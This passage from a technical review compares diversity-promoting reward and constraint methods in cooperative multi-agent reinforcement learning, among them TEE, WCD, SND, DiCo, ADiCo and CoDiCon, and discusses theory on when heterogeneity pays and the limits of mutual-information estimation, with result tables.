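| 8m | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 0.43 | 0.91 |

The bonus evidently did not stop the marines from fighting well together. Li and Zhu conclude that TEE balances exploration with uniform behaviour, but the reward contains nothing that detects when uniform behaviour is better. The bonus has a weight of only 0.05 on these maps, so the reward for winning may outweigh it. Marines can also shoot the same target from different positions, and spreading out may help by exposing fewer of them at a time.

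The size of TEE's gains is less certain. The paper gives QMIX's win rate on "10m_vs_11m" as 0.43 in one place and 0.57 in another. It also lists only the observation and the last action as inputs to the agents' network, so the QMIX teams apparently did not receive the agent index. On "5m_vs_6m", adding the index more than doubled the win rate of Fu and colleagues' shared policy, so it may be a much simpler way to get some of TEE's gain on that map.

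### Why mutual information stops growing

Another objection to identity rewards is that they cannot exceed log n, and agents reach this maximum as soon as an observer can always tell them apart, however small the difference between them. *Wasserstein Distance Maximizing Intrinsic Control* describes a similar problem for single agents that learn skills. According to its abstract, a KL divergence is largest when skills visit distinct states, "even if those states are not far apart".

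The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart two distributions are. If we picture them as piles of sand, it is the smallest average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. Suppose two agents each patrol a one-metre stretch of a corridor, and each is equally likely to be anywhere in its own stretch. The table shows how both measures change as the second agent's stretch moves away from the first's.

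| Offset between the stretches (metres) | Information about identity (nats) | Wasserstein distance (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.347 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 10 |

Up to one metre, mutual information and the Wasserstein distance rise together. Beyond that, the stretches no longer overlap and position identifies the agent with certainty, so moving further apart no longer increases mutual information, but it still increases the Wasserstein distance. *Wasserstein Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly observes that skill policies trained on mutual information can be easy to tell apart and still explore too little of the state space.

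Because the Wasserstein distance has no upper limit, rewarding it can keep agents apart when they should stay together. In the matching game from the section on CDS, exact mutual information could not outweigh the task's reward as long as β was below 1.44. With a Wasserstein bonus of β times the distance, two agents that would earn 1 for meeting earn more by separating if they can get more than 1/β apart. The safe range for β therefore depends on the size of the map and the units of distance.

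### WCD: Wasserstein distance in a learned space

*Encouraging metric-aware diversity in contrastive representation space* (Li and Zhu, 2025) applies this idea to teams that share a network. Earlier methods had already used Wasserstein distances between agents' policies, but Li and Zhu argue that these methods were ineffective because agents with shared weights behave so similarly. If all the distances are close to zero, the agents can learn little from them about how to become different.

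Their method, WCD, therefore first learns a representation of trajectories using contrastive predictive coding, which trains an encoder to pick out the true next step of a trajectory from a set of alternatives. The encoder has to capture details that affect what happens next, so trajectories that look alike in their raw form can end up further apart. WCD then rewards agents for increasing the Wasserstein distance between their trajectory distributions in the learned representation. It computes this distance more efficiently with a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two points. Because a Wasserstein distance compares only two distributions, Li and Zhu also extend it to larger teams. They report better performance and exploration than existing methods on a range of cooperative tasks.

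However, distance in WCD's learned space depends on what helps the encoder predict the next step, whereas ten metres in the corridor is further than one metre whatever the agents have learned. If the encoder placed all distinguishable trajectories about equally far apart, the reward would level off much as mutual information does.

A learned space can also create differences that do not exist. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Wasserstein distances between learned representations to measure how much agents differ. Without a model of the environment, the encoders may represent even identical agents differently, so the measured distance between them may not be zero. In the paper's experiments, these false distances were small enough that the measure could still separate identical agents from different ones. But the study only measures behaviour, whereas agents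 rewarded for distance have an incentive to seek out situations where the encoder exaggerates it.

In *Learning Joint Behaviors with Large Variations*, Li and Zhu use distance at the level of the whole team. They learn a representation of joint behaviour under a Lipschitz constraint, which limits how quickly the representation can change as the behaviour changes.

### Is distance what makes the difference?

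Work on single agents casts doubt on whether these methods succeed because they replace mutual information with a distance. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, analyse METRA, a leading method for learning skills without a task reward. METRA draws a random direction z for each episode and maps each state s to a point φ(s). At every step, the agent receives

(φ(s′) − φ(s))·z,

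which is how far it has moved in direction z. METRA's creators present this as maximising a Wasserstein version of mutual information. That interpretation requires a limit on the length of every step in the learned space. Zheng and colleagues point out that METRA limits only the average. In their test, the average squared length came to 0.988, close to the limit of 1, but individual steps varied.

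They then show that the loss METRA uses to learn φ is approximately a contrastive lower bound on ordinary mutual information. If v is a step in the learned space and z′ a randomly drawn direction, the bound averages

v·z − log E[exp(v·z′)].

METRA's reward keeps the first term and drops the second, which Zheng and colleagues call the "anti-exploration term". With just two opposite directions, +1 and −1, the full expression gives 0.566, 0.691 and 0.693 for steps of 1, 3 and 10 in the correct direction. It levels off at ln 2 because the direction is already obvious. Without the second term, the reward is 1, 3 and 10.

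Zheng and colleagues tested both parts of this explanation on a simulated four-legged robot. When they replaced METRA's loss for φ with the contrastive bound, the robot covered as much ground as before. They also built a simpler method, CSF, which learns φ from the contrastive bound and uses the reward without the second term. CSF roughly matched METRA on most of their tasks, but it failed to discover useful skills when they put the second term back. Mutual information was therefore enough for learning the representation but not for the reward. This supports the complaint that information rewards discourage exploration, but weakens the case that a Wasserstein distance is needed to fix the problem.

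The result may not carry over directly to teams. METRA's skills can point in any direction, so the information about them has no fixed upper limit like log n, and a single agent has no teammates to coordinate with. But TEE, like CSF, trains its encoder with a contrastive loss and then uses a reward without that limit. An equivalent test would be to train TEE's agents on log n minus the contrastive loss, with the same encoder, and see whether they still find the most distant room in Pac-Men.

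## Which tasks reward different behaviour, and methods that adjust its level

The bonuses in EOI, CDS, R3DM and TEE do not depend on whether different behaviour helps with the task. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok find that whether a team reward makes different behaviour worthwhile depends on how it combines the agents' contributions. Other recent methods measure how differently the agents act, and either hold that measure at a chosen level or adjust it according to the team's results.

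### Efforts and the heterogeneity gain

The theory of Amir and colleagues has N agents and M tasks. Agent i puts effort r_ij into task j. Its efforts cannot be negative, and together they cannot exceed 1. An inner aggregator T combines all the agents' efforts on one task into a score, and an outer aggregator U combines the M scores into the team's reward:

R = U(T(efforts on task 1), …, T(efforts on task M)).

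Both aggregators treat their inputs symmetrically, so it doesn't matter which agent does which task. Neither may fall when an input rises. Simple examples are the minimum, the mean and the maximum. If the inner aggregator is the maximum, one fully committed agent is enough for a task. If the outer aggregator is the minimum, the reward depends on the lowest-scoring task, so the team has to cover every task.

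The heterogeneity gain is

ΔR = R_het − R_hom.

R_het is the best reward possible when each agent may divide its effort as it likes, and R_hom is the best possible when all agents must divide their effort the same way.

With two agents, two tasks, an inner maximum and an outer minimum, specialists that each work on a different task give both tasks a score of 1 and earn 1. Identical agents that put a share c of their effort into one task and 1 − c into the other earn the smaller of the two, which is at most 1/2, so the gain from different behaviour is 1/2. With an inner mean, the two task scores add up to 1 when the agents use all their effort, so the smaller score cannot exceed 1/2. Identical agents reach 1/2 by splitting their effort evenly, so the gain is zero.

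The second result changes if agents cannot split their effort. Identical agents must then choose the same task, so the other task scores 0 and the team earns no reward. Specialists still earn 1/2, so the gain is 1/2. Whether a task rewards different behaviour can therefore depend on both the reward and what a single agent can do.

The games used earlier to examine CDS fit this scheme. For example, the matching game has an inner minimum and an outer maximum, and its gain is zero.

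### Why curvature decides

When agents can divide their effort freely, the general results depend on whether a task's score rises or falls when the same total effort comes from fewer agents. A function is Schur-convex if it never falls when its inputs become more unequal but keep the same sum, and Schur-concave if it never falls when they become more equal under the same condition. The maximum is Schur-convex, the minimum is Schur-concave, and the mean is both because it depends only on the total.

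By Theorem 3.2, the gain is zero when the inner aggregator is Schur-concave. Identical agents can always copy the average allocation of a varied team. Each task then receives the same total effort, spread evenly across the agents, so its score is at least as high.

Theorem 3.1 covers inner aggregators that are strictly Schur-convex, meaning that any increase in inequality raises the score. If the outer aggregator also rises with every task's score, the gain is positive unless identical agents can do their best only by putting all their effort into a single task. The proof starts from the best identical allocation and raises the scores by concentrating the effort on each task in fewer agents, without changing the total. This isn't possible in the exceptional case because the effort is already as concentrated as it can be.

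Suppose there are two tasks, and each task's score is the sum of the agents' squared efforts on it. Two identical agents that each split their effort into c and 1 − c produce scores of 2c² and 2(1 − c)². If the team's reward is the sum of the scores, identical agents do best by putting all their effort into one task, which earns 2. Two specialists, one on each task, also earn 1 + 1 = 2, so specialising gains nothing. If the reward is instead the sum of the scores' square roots, identical agents earn √2 ≈ 1.41 however they split their effort, while specialists still earn 2, a gain of 0.59.

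Theorem 3.3 assumes that task scores are never negative, that a task nobody works on scores zero, and that the scores always have the same total. If the outer aggregator is also strictly Schur-convex, the team does best by putting all its effort into one task. Identical agents can do this too, so the gain is zero.

The largest gains therefore come from rewards in which a single agent can complete a task but the team must complete several tasks. The outer minimum does not meet the conditions of Theorem 3.1, because raising one score does not change the minimum if another score is lower. Amir and colleagues work out combinations of minimum, mean and maximum separately.

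They also apply the theory to two established games. In a team version of Colonel Blotto, agents distribute troops over several battlefields against a fixed opponent. Only the team's total number of troops on each battlefield matters, so identical agents can do as well as different ones. In level-based foraging, agents collect food on a grid, and each can stand on only one item at a time. If one agent can collect an item alone, identical agents gather one item per step, while agents that spread out can each gather one, up to the number of items available.

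### Testing the predictions

Amir and colleagues compared agents that each had their own network with agents that shared one. Their first test was a game in which agents allocate their effort once and observe nothing. With four agents, four tasks and an inner maximum, the theory predicts a gain of 0.75 when effort is divisible, whether the outer function is a minimum or a mean. The measured gains were 0.69 with the minimum and 0.72 with the mean. When each agent had to choose a single task, the measured gains matched the predictions exactly.

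Two further tests involve movement. In goal capture, agents move towards goals, and an agent's effort on a goal depends on how close it is to that goal compared with the others. In tag, two agents chase two scripted opponents, and an agent's effort on an opponent is 0 until the agent catches that opponent and 1 afterwards. The table compares the measured gains, averaged over nine training runs, with the predictions for two agents and two tasks.

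| Outer aggregator | Inner aggregator | Predicted, divisible effort | Measured, goal capture | Predicted, all-or-nothing effort | Measured, tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Minimum | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Minimum | Mean | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.68 |
| Minimum | Maximum | 0.5 | 0.21 | 1 | 3.47 |
| Mean | Minimum | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.03 |
| Mean | Mean | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Mean | Maximum | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
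| Maximum | Minimum | 0 | −0.08 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Maximum | Mean | 0 | −0.07 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Maximum | Maximum | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | −0.30 |

The sizes of the gains are not directly comparable, because agents need time to reach their goals and the tag reward accumulates over an episode. But the measured gains are clearly positive mainly where the theory predicts them. The weakest case is tag with an outer mean and an inner maximum. Its gain of 0.36 has a standard deviation of 1.44 across runs, so it could easily be zero.

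True gains cannot be negative, since agents that are free to differ can also act alike. The negative measurements reflect slower learning. When all agents have to go to the same goal, agents with separate networks take longer to learn to choose the same one, and they had not caught up with the shared network by the end of training. In the one-step game with eight agents and eight tasks, they finished 0.75 behind it for one combination.

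The football test adds a reward of this kind to a simulator's ordinary football reward. The two tasks are staying near the ball and staying near an opponent. With an inner maximum, separate networks gained 1.76 under an outer minimum and 1.18 under an outer mean. Two control rewards, for which the theory predicts no gain, gave 0.01 and −0.08. The results matched the theory's predictions even though the theory covered only part of the reward.

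### Searching for rewards that favour difference

Amir and colleagues also built a search method, Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS), for environments too complex to analyse by hand. It trains two teams in the same environment, one whose agents have separate networks and one whose agents share a network. It periodically changes the environment's parameters to widen the gap between the two teams' returns, using gradients computed by differentiating through the simulator. It can also search for environments where the gap is small.

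HetGPS was tested on goal capture with adjustable aggregators. A single parameter moves each aggregator smoothly from the minimum, through the mean, to the maximum. When both aggregators started at the mean, HetGPS moved the inner one towards the maximum and the outer one towards the minimum, as the theory predicts. It reached the same arrangement in three runs that started from the opposite one. The search added about 25% to training time. It isn't guaranteed to find the best parameters, and the tested version needs a differentiable simulator.

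### When a shared network is enough

The theory is about differences in behaviour, but the experiments compare agents that share a network with agents that have separate ones. Agents that share a network can still act differently if they observe different things. Amir and colleagues showed this in goal capture, using the reward with an outer minimum and an inner maximum, by giving the agents a sensor that detects nearby teammates. As they extended the sensor's range, the measured gain from separate networks shrank and eventually disappeared, because agents with a shared network could see one another and choose different goals. The task still rewarded different behaviour, but the agents no longer needed separate networks to produce it.

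But relying on observations can make a team fragile. In *System Neural Diversity*, Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2025) trained two robots to carry an unevenly loaded bar through a gap. Robots sharing one network earned as much reward as robots with separate networks, because each robot could infer from its observations which end it was carrying. When they added noise to the observations after training, the separate networks lost less performance.

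The theory has other limits. It applies only where the reward depends on efforts that an observer can assign to tasks, which may exclude jobs such as several robots handling one object. It assumes that all agents are equally capable. It also leaves out how actions change the environment, although agents may need to differ because none of them can reach every place in time. Finally, it describes the best possible teams, which a learning algorithm may not find.

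### Measuring difference: SND

To control how much agents differ, a method needs a way to measure it. Bettini and colleagues propose System Neural Diversity (SND), which is the average distance between agents' action distributions:

SND = 2/(n(n−1)|O|) Σ_{i<j} Σ_{o∈O} W₂(π_i(o), π_j(o)).

Here O is a set of observations collected while the agents act, |O| is its size, and π_i(o) is agent i's action distribution for observation o. W₂ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that averages squared distances and then takes the square root. For normal distributions with independent action dimensions, means μ and standard deviations σ, it has an exact formula:

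W₂ = √(‖μ_i − μ_j‖² + ‖σ_i − σ_j‖²).

SND evaluates every agent's policy on every observation, including those that only one agent received. It therefore measures how differently agents would act in the same situation, as CDS's action term does in practice, rather than how well their behaviour identifies them.

The researchers prefer the Wasserstein distance (W₂) to the KL divergence because policies often become more predictable during training. Suppose two agents' actions have means 1 apart and the same standard deviation. If that standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.1, the KL divergence rises from 0.5 to 50, while W₂ stays at 1.

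Team size also affects SND and mutual information differently. If every pair of agents is a distance x apart, SND equals x for any number of agents. In a navigation task where each agent had its own goal, SND stayed between 1.42 and 1.51 as the team grew from two agents to eight. Over the same range, the maximum information about identity rises from 0.69 to 2.08 nats. If the agents form two equal groups with clearly different behaviour, the information is ln 2 for any team size, but SND falls as the groups grow because a larger share of pairs behave alike. With two goals, SND was 1.49 for two agents, 0.98 for four and 0.81 for eight.

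When four agents had the same goal, SND fell close to zero even though each had its own network. The researchers suggest taking such a result as a sign that a shared network would do just as well and learn faster.

### DiCo: fixing the amount of difference

Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turn this measure into a constraint. Their method, Diversity Control (DiCo), splits each agent's policy into a shared part π_h and an individual part π_{h,i}, and rescales the individual part:

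π_i(o) = π_h(o) + (SND_des/ŜND) π_{h,i}(o).

SND_des is the chosen target SND, and ŜND is the SND of the individual parts before rescaling. The sum applies to the action distribution's parameters, such as its mean, not to the sampled actions.

The shared part cancels when we subtract one agent's policy from another's, so only the individual parts affect the distance between the two policies. Multiplying those parts by a number multiplies every distance by the same number. If two agents' individual parts are +0.2 and −0.2 for every observation, they are 0.4 apart. A target distance of 1 then requires a scaling factor of 2.5, which turns the parts into +0.5 and −0.5.

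The target sets only the average distance between the agents. If the individual parts are +0.4 and −0.4 for half the observations and zero for the rest, the average distance is again 0.4. After scaling, the agents are 2 apart for half the observations and identical for the rest. Training on the task's reward determines for which observations the agents differ. DiCo fixes the average effect of the individual parts, while the L1 penalty in CDS only discourages large ones.

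Bettini and colleagues prove that the rescaled policies have exactly the chosen SND. In practice, DiCo estimates ŜND from training batches and smooths it over time, so how closely the policies match the target depends on how well those batches represent what agents see. In the paper's navigation experiment, the measured SND stayed at its target throughout training. Where a task limits the size of actions, agents might satisfy the constraint with different outputs beyond the limit, which the environment then cuts back to the same action, so the researchers add a way to discourage this.

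DiCo replaces the reward for different behaviour with a constraint. Agents learn from the task's reward alone, so no bonus for being recognisable can outweigh it. But the constraint restricts which policies they can learn. In the matching game, any positive target would force the two agents' policies to differ, even though the team does best when they are the same. A badly chosen target can therefore lower performance, just as a badly chosen bonus can.

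### What different targets do

In the navigation experiment, two agents receive the same observations and each has its own goal. With a target of zero, they have identical policies and stop midway between the goals. With higher targets, they act differently between the goals, where they need to move in opposite directions, and act similarly where both goals lie in the same direction. Agents with separate, unconstrained policies sometimes differed in places where it did not help.

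In a game of tag with two chasers and one opponent, unconstrained agents reached an SND of about 0.3, and both chased the opponent directly. Fixing SND at 0.3 gave the same reward. At 0.6 the reward almost doubled, and the chasers learned to trap the opponent from two sides or block its escape. Higher targets also helped four agents collect four pieces of food and three agents explore a map. In a task where agents push a package together, a target below the unconstrained level improved training. For most tasks, these results come from three to five training runs.

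*The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) uses DiCo to study teams with a shared reward, including teams of physically identical agents. Earlier research had paid less attention to such agents' need to behave differently.

DiCo works with continuous actions, such as forces, while SMAC and Google Research Football use discrete ones. DiCo's results therefore cannot be compared directly with those of CDS or R3DM.

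Bettini and colleagues say DiCo's main limitation is that choosing a target requires knowledge of the task. The targets that worked best were 0.6 in tag, 5 in exploration and 6 in food collection, so the best target for one task is little guide to the best for another. Bettini and colleagues suggest trying several targets, or setting only an upper or lower limit and adjusting the policies when they cross it.

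### ADiCo: finding the target during training

Patel and Jerath (2026), in *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the target while the agents learn. Their method, Adaptive Diversity Control (ADiCo), uses extremum-seeking control, an engineering technique that finds a system's best setting without a model of the system. It moves the setting slightly up and down and measures whether performance rises and falls with it.

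Let θ̂ be the current estimate of the best SND target. In training cycle k, ADiCo gives DiCo the target

θ_k = θ̂_k + a sin φ_k,

where a is the size of the oscillation and φ_k is its phase, which advances each cycle. The agents train with this target, and ADiCo then measures their average return over 200 episodes. A filter removes slow changes in the return, such as the general improvement from learning. ADiCo multiplies what remains by sin φ_k, smooths the result over several cycles and moves θ̂ in the direction it indicates.

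Suppose the return is 0.02 above its trend when the target is highest, where the sine is 1, and 0.02 below when the target is lowest, where the sine is −1. Multiplying each deviation by its sine gives +0.02 both times, so ADiCo raises θ̂. If the return is higher at the lower target, both products are negative and θ̂ falls. Near the best target, the return is about the same on either side, so the products cancel and θ̂ barely changes.

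Patel and Jerath tested ADiCo with three agents on a navigation task with one, two or three goals, using five training runs for each. SND settled near 0 with one goal, around 0.8 with two and between 1.2 and 1.3 with three. The two-goal value is about two-thirds of the three-goal value, as expected when one pair of agents shares a goal and the other two pairs do not.

ADiCo's returns were comparable to those of DiCo with the best of nine fixed targets. Finding that target took nine runs of 12 million frames each, while ADiCo needed one. With three goals, ADiCo reached a similar SND whether its target started at 0, 0.5 or 1.0.

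In another task, Balance, three agents support a platform and carry a ball to a goal. The researchers tested balls with masses of 2, 3 and 4. ADiCo kept SND low in each case and did as well as DiCo with a target of zero. When they let SND develop freely, it rose while the reward fell, and performance collapsed with the heaviest ball. The version with a target of zero split its policies in the same way but still did well, which suggests that the growing differences between agents contributed to the collapse.

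But ADiCo started at an SND of zero in these tests, which was already a good target for Balance. The tests show that it can keep a good low target, but not that it can reach one from a higher starting point. The researchers tried other starting points only in navigation with three goals, where a high target works well.

It is also unclear why ADiCo finished the three-goal task in fewer steps than DiCo did with its best fixed target, 1.0. The nine fixed targets included 1.3, close to where ADiCo settled, so the advantage may come from changing the target during training rather than from its final value. A version that stopped adjusting the target once it seemed to have settled took longer to finish episodes. Patel and Jerath note that this version stopped both the oscillation and any further adjustment of θ̂, so the comparison cannot show which of the two helped.

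They name several other limits. Returns also change as agents learn or opponents adapt, which can mislead the method. ADiCo may settle on a target that is better than nearby targets but not the best overall. It sets one target for the whole team, although some roles may call for more difference than others, and it adjusts that target only during training.

### CoDiCon: learning the reward from the team's results

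In *Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity*, Mai, Yin and colleagues (2025) keep an intrinsic reward but learn it. In their method, CoDiCon, a network gives each agent a different reward for its current action, so that the agents are ranked against one another. Each agent has its own policy and learns from the team's reward plus a multiple of its own intrinsic reward.

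CoDiCon calculates how a small change in the intrinsic rewards would alter the agents' next policy update, and how that update would affect the team's return. It then adjusts the reward network in the direction that raises the return. PMIC uses returns only to sort past episodes into good and bad ones.

The algorithm only partly keeps the objective equal to the task's reward, although Mai and colleagues present the method as doing so. Two extra terms in the reward network's training, which do not depend on the team's return, push the intrinsic rewards apart and towards a fixed sequence of numbers drawn at random before training. These terms seem to help, since removing both lowered performance on two StarCraft maps.

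In their version of Pac-Men, each of four agents starts near a different room, and the bottom room holds the most dots. With only 17 steps, the team does best if two agents go there, which leaves another room empty. CoDiCon's agents learned to do this, while EOI's went to four different rooms. EOI's bonus favours such a spread but may not have caused it, because MAPPO, which has no bonus, also missed the best strategy.

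CoDiCon also had the best results on three football exercises and most of six StarCraft maps, and was about level with EOI on "2c_vs_64zg".

### Changing behaviour when something happens

DiCo ties each individual policy to one agent, and ADiCo inherits this. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Büchi, Flageat and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents often need to change roles partway through a task. In the paper's Pressure Plate task, an agent must hold down a plate to keep a door open while its teammates pass through. A teammate then holds down a plate on the other side so that the first agent can follow.

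Their method gives all agents a shared policy and each agent a small set of extra weights. When an event occurs, such as a door opening or a teammate disappearing, another network generates new extra weights from the agents' observations and the event. These stay fixed until the next event. The method controls diversity with DiCo's rescaling but uses a different measure, Neural Manifold Diversity, which averages the distances between the behaviours in use across many parallel episodes, regardless of which agents are using them.

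Büchi and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the rescaling removes the part of each learning step that would change the measured diversity. They conclude that controlling diversity does not interfere with maximising the reward. The result also means that the task's reward cannot correct a bad diversity target. In their tests, performance changed little across targets that differed by a factor of about 100, so the choice of target may matter less for their method than for DiCo.

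The method completed at least 95% of episodes on four established tasks, including a football task where all the other methods stayed near zero. It was also the only method to solve Pressure Plate. When the researchers generated the extra weights only once, at the start, the last agent remained stuck behind the door.

Part of the advantage may come from better information, because the network that generates the weights receives every agent's observations whenever an event occurs, even after training, while agents trained with DiCo use only their own observations. Designers also have to specify in advance what counts as an event.

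### Roles for language models

Teams of language models often divide labour through roles set by written instructions instead of a reward. Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such roles in *Beyond Division of Labor*. In each team, one model played three agents: a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer. The Reviewer decided when to submit an answer to an evaluator that knew the solution, and the evaluator either accepted it or returned a hint. In a comparison team, all three agents received the same general instruction, with no roles.

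The roles made the agents specialise. On competition mathematics problems, all three agents gave their own final answer in at most 12% of first rounds with roles, and in at least 85% without them. But the teams' first submitted answers were no more accurate with roles. Accuracy was the same for the model gemma-4 and five percentage points lower for gpt-oss. Any of the agents could attempt the whole problem, and since they were all the same model, dividing the work added no new ability.

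Roles made a larger difference after a wrong answer. Gemma-4 teams with roles later solved 22% of the problems they had first answered wrongly, compared with 61% for teams without roles. The Reviewer often withheld answers, so the team received fewer hints. On a smaller set of 400 problems, Yang and colleagues kept the role instructions but submitted an answer in every round, and the recovery rate rose from 20% to 61%. This test, run once with one model, suggests that roles hurt recovery mainly by letting one agent decide when to ask for feedback, rather than by making the agents specialise.

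## The estimators compared, and results from other teams

The table puts the rewards of six methods side by side, leaving out the weights that scale them.

| Reward | Intended quantity | What the method computes | Bound | Maximum | What it also rewards by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOI | Information between an observation and identity | A classifier's probability for the correct agent | Neither | 1 per step | Being recognisable from a starting position |
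| CDS, action term | Information an action adds about identity | Disagreement among the agents' softmax policies | Neither | ln n per step | Reaching histories where absent teammates would act differently |
| CDS, observation term | Information the next observation adds about identity | Difference between predictions with and without identity | Neither | None | Observations that are far apart in their units, or unpredictable if β1 < 1 |
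| R3DM | Information between a role and what follows | Disagreement across role vectors, plus a difference between two predictions | Neither | ln n per step for the first part, none for the second | Different role vectors for agents that should do the same job |
| Social influence | Information between one agent's action and a teammate's | Change in the teammate's policy compared with a counterfactual average | Near exact with known policies, neither with learned ones | On average, the log of the number of actions, per teammate | Getting in a teammate's way |
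| PMIC | Information between state and joint action, high in good episodes and low in bad ones | One estimate from good episodes minus another from bad ones | Neither, for current behaviour | 0 for the first part, none for the second | Resembling past successes, whatever the information |
| TEE | Entropy of the agents' trajectories | Distance between teammates in a learned space | Neither | None | Repeating the same spread in every episode |

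CDS and R3DM both have to estimate what an observer who doesn't know the agent's identity or role would expect, and errors in that estimate raise the reward. EOI avoids this problem because it uses a single observation.

The rewards' maximum values probably affect behaviour more. None of the identity or role rewards is limited to ln n over a whole episode, so agents can keep collecting reward for a difference they established long ago. When one of these methods does well, its success is due to the reward it computes, which may have little to do with mutual information.

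### How much information samples can confirm

Better networks cannot remove every obstacle to estimating information. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered procedures that take N samples and return a safe lower bound, meaning a number that lies below the true information at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. They proved that with 50 or more samples, any such procedure has at least a 96% chance of returning no more than

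2 ln N + 5

nats, however high the true information is.

The proof uses the birthday paradox. If N draws from a variable are all different, the variable may have an enormous number of possible values, or only some multiple of N², since N draws from that many values rarely include a repeat. In the second case, its entropy is at most 2 ln N plus a constant, and so is the information it shares with any other variable. A procedure that must not overestimate in either case therefore cannot return a higher number. For a KL divergence in which one of the two distributions is fully known, the limit is ln N.

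Identity information stays well below these limits, because it never exceeds ln n and a data set with at least one sample from each agent has N ≥ n. With 50 samples, the first limit is 12.8 nats, which identity information could reach only in a team of about 370,000 agents.

Sampling error is also manageable. If two agents go left with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the log ratio averages 0.368 nats with a standard deviation of 0.659, so a thousand independent actions give the average to within about 0.02. Overfitting is a bigger risk. A classifier applied to observations it was trained on may have memorised which agent saw them, and its estimate can then be close to ln n even if all the agents behave alike.

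In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) tested estimators on photographs paired by label. There were ten labels, so the information could not exceed ln 10 = 2.30 nats, which is also the ceiling for identity information in a team of ten. When they first compressed each image to 16 numbers, MINE and the contrastive estimator InfoNCE came within 0.03 nats of the true value. Neural estimators of this type failed on uncompressed images. This suggests that identity information should be easy to estimate from a short list of game features and much harder to estimate from raw video.

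The limit can matter for PMIC, which estimates the mutual information between the global state and the joint action. If 24 agents each have five actions, that information can be as high as 24 ln 5 = 38.6 nats, and any procedure would need at least about 20 million samples to reliably guarantee a value that high. But PMIC's estimate only has to rise and fall with the right behaviour, so the limit is a stronger objection to reporting the estimate as a measurement than to using it as a reward.

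### Ways around the limit

McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guarantee of a lower bound. They write mutual information as a difference between two entropies and estimate each from how well a trained model predicts the data. The resulting estimate can be too high or too low, but in their synthetic tests it was more accurate than the lower bounds. With β1 = 1, the observation term in CDS has the same form, since it subtracts one network's prediction error from another's.

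But the difference can be much smaller than the quantities being subtracted. Suppose an observation has 80 independent, normally distributed components, and the network without identity overestimates each variance by 20%. The error is 0.008 nats per component, but it adds up to 0.63 nats, more than half the 1.10 nats that three agents' identities can provide. Foresti and colleagues describe a related bias that arises because separately trained models can be inconsistent with each other. CDS does not force the prediction without identity to equal the average of the predictions for each agent.

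Estimators such as MINE compare real pairs of samples with shuffled ones. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) shows that their variance can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. The original MINE formula averages exp(T) over shuffled pairs, and a few rare pairs can dominate that average. PMIC's version uses log(1 + exp(T)) instead, which grows far more slowly. The paper also finds that existing estimators fail basic consistency tests, such as whether the estimate for independent pairs of variables taken together equals the sum of the estimates for each pair.

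*Mutual Information Multinomial Estimation* (2024) notes that the InfoNCE estimate has low variance but cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of samples it compares. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025), Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman saw the estimate level off at about 7 bits, or 4.85 nats, with batches of 128. TEE's contrastive loss compares one history vector from each agent, so its estimate cannot exceed ln n, where n is the number of agents.

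Abdelaleem and colleagues are more optimistic about cases where a few hidden variables account for the whole dependence. They obtained reliable estimates for variables with 500 dimensions from as few as 256 samples. Their procedure repeats the estimate on smaller subsets of the data, corrects for any trend with sample size, and flags results that don't stabilize. Identity is a simple variable with n values, so it seems a good candidate for this procedure. Such a check could help show whether the learned identity weights in CDS did worse than uniform ones because they were inaccurate.

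Foresti and colleagues restate the limit more broadly, arguing that any estimator that makes no assumptions about the distribution needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the information. In their analysis of MINDE, an estimator based on diffusion models, however, the number of samples grows more slowly if the information is spread over many components, with a limited amount in each. A large team's joint action could fit this description, since no agent's action carries more information than the logarithm of its number of options. In a test with 64 dimensions and 128 nats of true information, MINDE estimated about 100 nats for one distribution and only 50 for another. No type of estimator was best throughout their benchmark.

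### What happens when a rival runs the methods

Li and Zhu tested earlier rewards alongside TEE on sixteen tasks, with five training runs for each. In SCDS, their version of CDS, the agents share all their weights. The table gives average scores for eleven of the tasks and the mean over all sixteen.

| Task | QMIX | EOI | SCDS | PMIC | TEE with QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Men | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
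| 3s5z | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| corridor | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| MMM2 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| protoss_5_vs_5 (SMACv2) | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Football, three attackers | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.79 |
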